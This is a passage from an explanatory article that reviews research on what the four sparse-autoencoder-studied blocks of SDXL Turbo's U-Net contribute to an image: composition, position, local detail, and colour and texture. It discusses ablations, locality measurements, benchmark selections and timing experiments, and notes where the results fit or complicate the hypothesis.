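- mid.0 encodes abstract, low-level semantics
- up.0.0 adds local details, based on what the first two have produced
- up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style

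Surkov and colleagues call this a preliminary hypothesis, and they are less sure of mid.0 than of the other blocks. Their descriptions also vary. Their conference slides omit mid.0 and list "change style" under down.2.1, leaving colour and texture for up.0.1.

### What people already knew about the blocks

Two of these roles were already known. SDXL users called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, as the researchers acknowledge, citing a 2024 video by Matteo Spinelli. In an earlier paper, *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) fed a reference image into SDXL through different attention blocks. They found that up.0.1 captures the image's colour, material and atmosphere, while down.2.1 captures its spatial layout.

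*P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) had explored the general idea earlier by giving different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 different prompts. When the layers with a coarse image grid received "green lizard" and those with a fine grid received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts gave a green cube. The coarse layers therefore determined the object and the fine layers determined its colour. Style depended on all the layers to some extent, since it involves both shape and texture.

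All four SDXL Turbo blocks work on the same 16 × 16 grid, so grid size can't explain the differences between them. A similar test suggests that SDXL's blocks specialise too. In *Abstract-LoRA*, Hu (2026) changed the prompt for one block at a time and found that one block mainly affects the background, another affects the subject, and a third, already known from earlier work, affects style. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) reports that an earlier two-block split between subject and style was too coarse, and gets better results by dividing the work more finely among several blocks.

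All of these experiments change what a block receives. SAEs instead break down what the block adds, so they can reveal exceptions to its supposed role.

### Removing one block at a time

Surkov and colleagues first generated images from five prompts, removing the update of one block at a time. Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Removing up.0.1 suggested that this block adds most of the colours and textures. Removing up.0.0 affected local details but left the composition mostly intact. They found the effect of removing mid.0 hard to describe.

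This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers judged only a few images by eye. Removing a block also gives every later block an input unlike anything it normally receives. Down.2.1 is the first of the four blocks, so removing it also disturbs the other three. Some of its large effect on the composition may come from its position rather than a special role.

### What the features look like

In the example of the sloth at the barbecue, several of the most active features in up.0.1 control light and colour. Features 500 and 2727 each make an area lighter when changed in one direction and darker when changed in the other, and feature 3936 shifts colours between blue and orange. Object features do not usually have opposites like this. For example, weakening the umbrella feature in down.2.1 just removes the umbrellas.

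Other up.0.1 features represent patterns. The example prompts for feature 4955 describe an African wild dog, a woman in a leopard-print top and an ottoman with an animal print, which share a pattern but no object. The researchers painted areas of an image by hand and turned on texture features one at a time in those areas, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

The up.0.0 features mostly represent parts of things. In the sloth picture, feature 775 is active on the buttons of the suit, 1550 on collars and 153 on the animal's lower jaw. Down.2.1 has a feature for umbrellas and tents, whereas up.0.0 has one for the upper part of a tent (5005). Strengthening or weakening these features changes the picture as expected, but the images they produce from an empty prompt are abstract. This makes sense if up.0.0 adds details to objects that are already there.

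Mid.0 is harder to describe. Its features are active in consistent places, such as the bottom right of faces (feature 4755), people in the background (1388) or the left border of the main object (5102). But changing them has subtle effects, and with an empty prompt they barely affect the image. Surkov and colleagues suggest they may encode positions and relations between objects. The slides label feature 0 "inside", and its example prompts, which describe a guitar pedal with a tuner, an engagement ring and a sneaker, share no obvious object.

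The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict a location's row and column from the numbers entering each block. The classifiers were right 98.5% of the time for mid.0 and 95.6% to 99.4% of the time for the other three blocks, so information about position is available at all four. Because accuracy was similar across the blocks and the classifiers used each block's input instead of its update, the result gives no reason to think that mid.0 specialises in position.

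### Measuring texture and colour

To test the role of up.0.1 on more features, the researchers used CLIP to measure how similar empty-prompt images were to the word "texture". They also measured how much colour varies where a feature is active. For each feature, they took ten of its top images, averaged the colour of the active regions, and measured how far the pixels were from that average, so lower numbers mean more uniform colour.

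| | Texture score | Colour spread |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.13 | 90.7 |
| Real textures | 0.18 | not measured |

Up.0.1 has the highest texture score, higher even than photographs of real textures. But up.0.0, whose supposed role is local detail, scores as high as the photographs. This may be partly due to the test, which uses an empty prompt and turns the feature on everywhere in the image. A feature that draws a small detail wherever it is added could produce a repeating pattern, which CLIP might rate as a texture. If so, the score would partly measure how local a feature's effects are.

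The colour result separates the blocks more clearly. The average spread for up.0.1 is about 13% to 14% lower than for the other three blocks, which are nearly equal. There is still a lot of overlap, since the standard deviation for up.0.1 is 20.6. The result shows only that the features tend to be active on areas of similar colour. To find out whether they produce the colour, the researchers would have to strengthen each feature and measure how the colours change.

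### How far does an edit spread?

If down.2.1 sets the composition, changing one of its features should affect the whole picture, while a change in colour or detail should stay local. The researchers tested this by strengthening or weakening features in the images where each was most active. They measured how much the pixels changed inside the active area, where the feature's activation was higher than in half of the image's patches, and outside it, where the activation was zero.

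The paper labels each pair of results "outside/inside", and this appears to be a mistake. The researchers conclude that up.0.0 and up.0.1 features have stronger effects inside the active area, which follows only if the first number is the *inside* one. That order is also more plausible, because activation modulation adds nothing where the activation is zero. Anything that changes there must do so indirectly, through later layers. With the labels reversed, the results for β = −10 are:

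| Block | Change inside | Change outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148.2 | 116.0 | 1.3 |
| mid.0 | 69.2 | 32.2 | 2.1 |
| up.0.0 | 105.3 | 38.4 | 2.7 |
| up.0.1 | 125.0 | 26.8 | 4.7 |

Changing a down.2.1 feature affects the rest of the picture almost as much as the area where the feature is active. Changing an up.0.1 feature affects the active area nearly five times as much as the rest. Ranking the blocks by this ratio gives the same order at all four strengths, but the gap between up.0.0 and up.0.1 is smaller when features are strengthened. At β = 10, the ratio is 2.4 for up.0.0 and 2.8 for up.0.1.

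This is good evidence that the blocks differ, because it comes from interventions and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a feature. It is weaker evidence for their particular roles, because the ratio rises steadily from the first block to the last, which would also happen if earlier changes had more layers to spread through.

EPFL's project page describes the active regions as scattered in down.2.1 and up.0.1 but more concentrated in mid.0 and up.0.0. An up.0.1 feature can therefore be active across much of a picture and still be local, in the sense that it has little effect outside the regions where it is active.

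### The benchmark rarely picks the composition block

RIEBench selects features from all four blocks at once, so Surkov and colleagues could count how often it chose features from each block. Up.0.1 features are chosen most often for changes of colour, material, background and style, as the hypothesis predicts. Up.0.0 features are chosen most often in the other five categories, which include adding, deleting and replacing objects. Down.2.1 features are seldom chosen, which surprised the researchers.

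If down.2.1 determines what appears in the picture, its features should matter for turning a bunny into a pig. The benchmark probably misses them because it leaves little composition to change, though this is an inference that the researchers did not test. With the same noise and nearly the same prompt, the bunny and the pig probably have much the same size, position and framing, so features for these things would score close to zero.

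RIEBench may also underrate down.2.1 because it ranks features by activation, not effect. This is also an inference, but the locality results support it. Features from down.2.1 changed the image more than those from any other block at every strength tested, so a few of them could change an image more than many from up.0.0.

Neither explanation fully resolves the problem with the hypothesis. A pig is a different object from a bunny, and down.2.1 has many features for objects. A direct test would be to make the same edits with features from one block at a time and compare the results. Pose changes would be especially informative because they alter the arrangement of the picture.

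### Does composition come before style?

The hypothesis describes an order within the network, from composition to colour and style. Other researchers have looked for a similar order across denoising steps. The two orders are distinct, since SDXL Turbo runs all of its blocks even when it generates an image in a single step. But in a longer generation, a block that sets the composition should have most of its influence in the early steps.

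Surkov and colleagues tested this in SDXL by adding features during only some of the 25 generation steps. They added features such as "cartoon", "ear" and "tiger texture" to pictures of a pirate and a cat, and found that up.0.1 features take effect later than down.2.1 features. This is one of the more direct tests of the hypothesis, but it covers only a handful of features.

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) found a similar pattern in the same four blocks. Lei and Yao trained one SAE on all four blocks and all 50 steps of an SDXL generation, which let them follow features from block to block. For concepts such as "train" and "horse", prominent down.2.1 features were active early and then faded, while up.0.1 features became active later. Down.2.1's share of the activation generally fell over time, but the block remained the largest contributor for most concepts. These results complement the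 EPFL test because they show when features are active, not when they change the image. They also show that up.0.1 has features related to objects.

Studies of whole models agree that layout forms early. *CAST* (2026) compared the prompt with three newer models' predictions of the finished image at every denoising step. The match improved steeply during the first 10% to 20% of denoising and then levelled off, by which point the main layout was visible. Tinaz and colleagues found that style can be changed in the middle stages, but that only minor changes to texture are possible in the last stages.

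Colour doesn't fit this order so well. In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) added and removed words from the prompt at different stages of a Stable Diffusion generation. Layout and overall colours appeared first, then content, then material and style. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) also places colour in the early stages, along with style. Up.0.1 may mainly control local colour and texture after the general palette is set, but none of these studies tested that.

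When style is set during image generation also depends on the style. When Zhang and colleagues removed the painter's name from the prompt during the first half of the process, a Picasso-style painting lost its style, but a Monet-style one kept it. Removing the name later took away Monet's brushstrokes and had little effect on the Picasso. This makes sense because Picasso's style lies largely in the shapes and Monet's in the surface. Both results would be hard to explain with a single "style block".

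### Where the roles overlap

The division between the blocks is not strict. In the first version of the paper, Surkov and colleagues noted that the distinctions blurred when they examined features without choosing them for a particular prompt. For example, down.2.1 has features for anime and cartoon styles, and some up.0.1 features add or remove parts of the scene, such as a dog's eyes.

"Composition" is also a loose name for what down.2.1 does. Removing the block changes layout (size, orientation and framing), but most of the 20 published captions for its features name kinds of things, such as brooches, sneakers and indoor plants, and at least two are about textures. The project page describes the block as defining what the image will show, which fits these features better than layout alone.

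Style is also hard to confine to a few features. Lei and Yao tried to erase five styles, including cyberpunk and Van Gogh, by suppressing the features most associated with them in each block. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 generally weakened the styles but did not fully remove them. They think the main difficulty is finding the right features, because a style like cyberpunk is spread across neon signs, reflections and lighting throughout the scene.

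The least tested part of the hypothesis is that up.0.0 adds details based on what down.2.1 and mid.0 have produced. Surkov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied each block in isolation. They suggest using methods from language-model research that trace how features in one layer affect features in another. For example, researchers could turn on the tent feature in down.2.1 and check whether the feature for the upper part of a tent becomes active in up.0.0.
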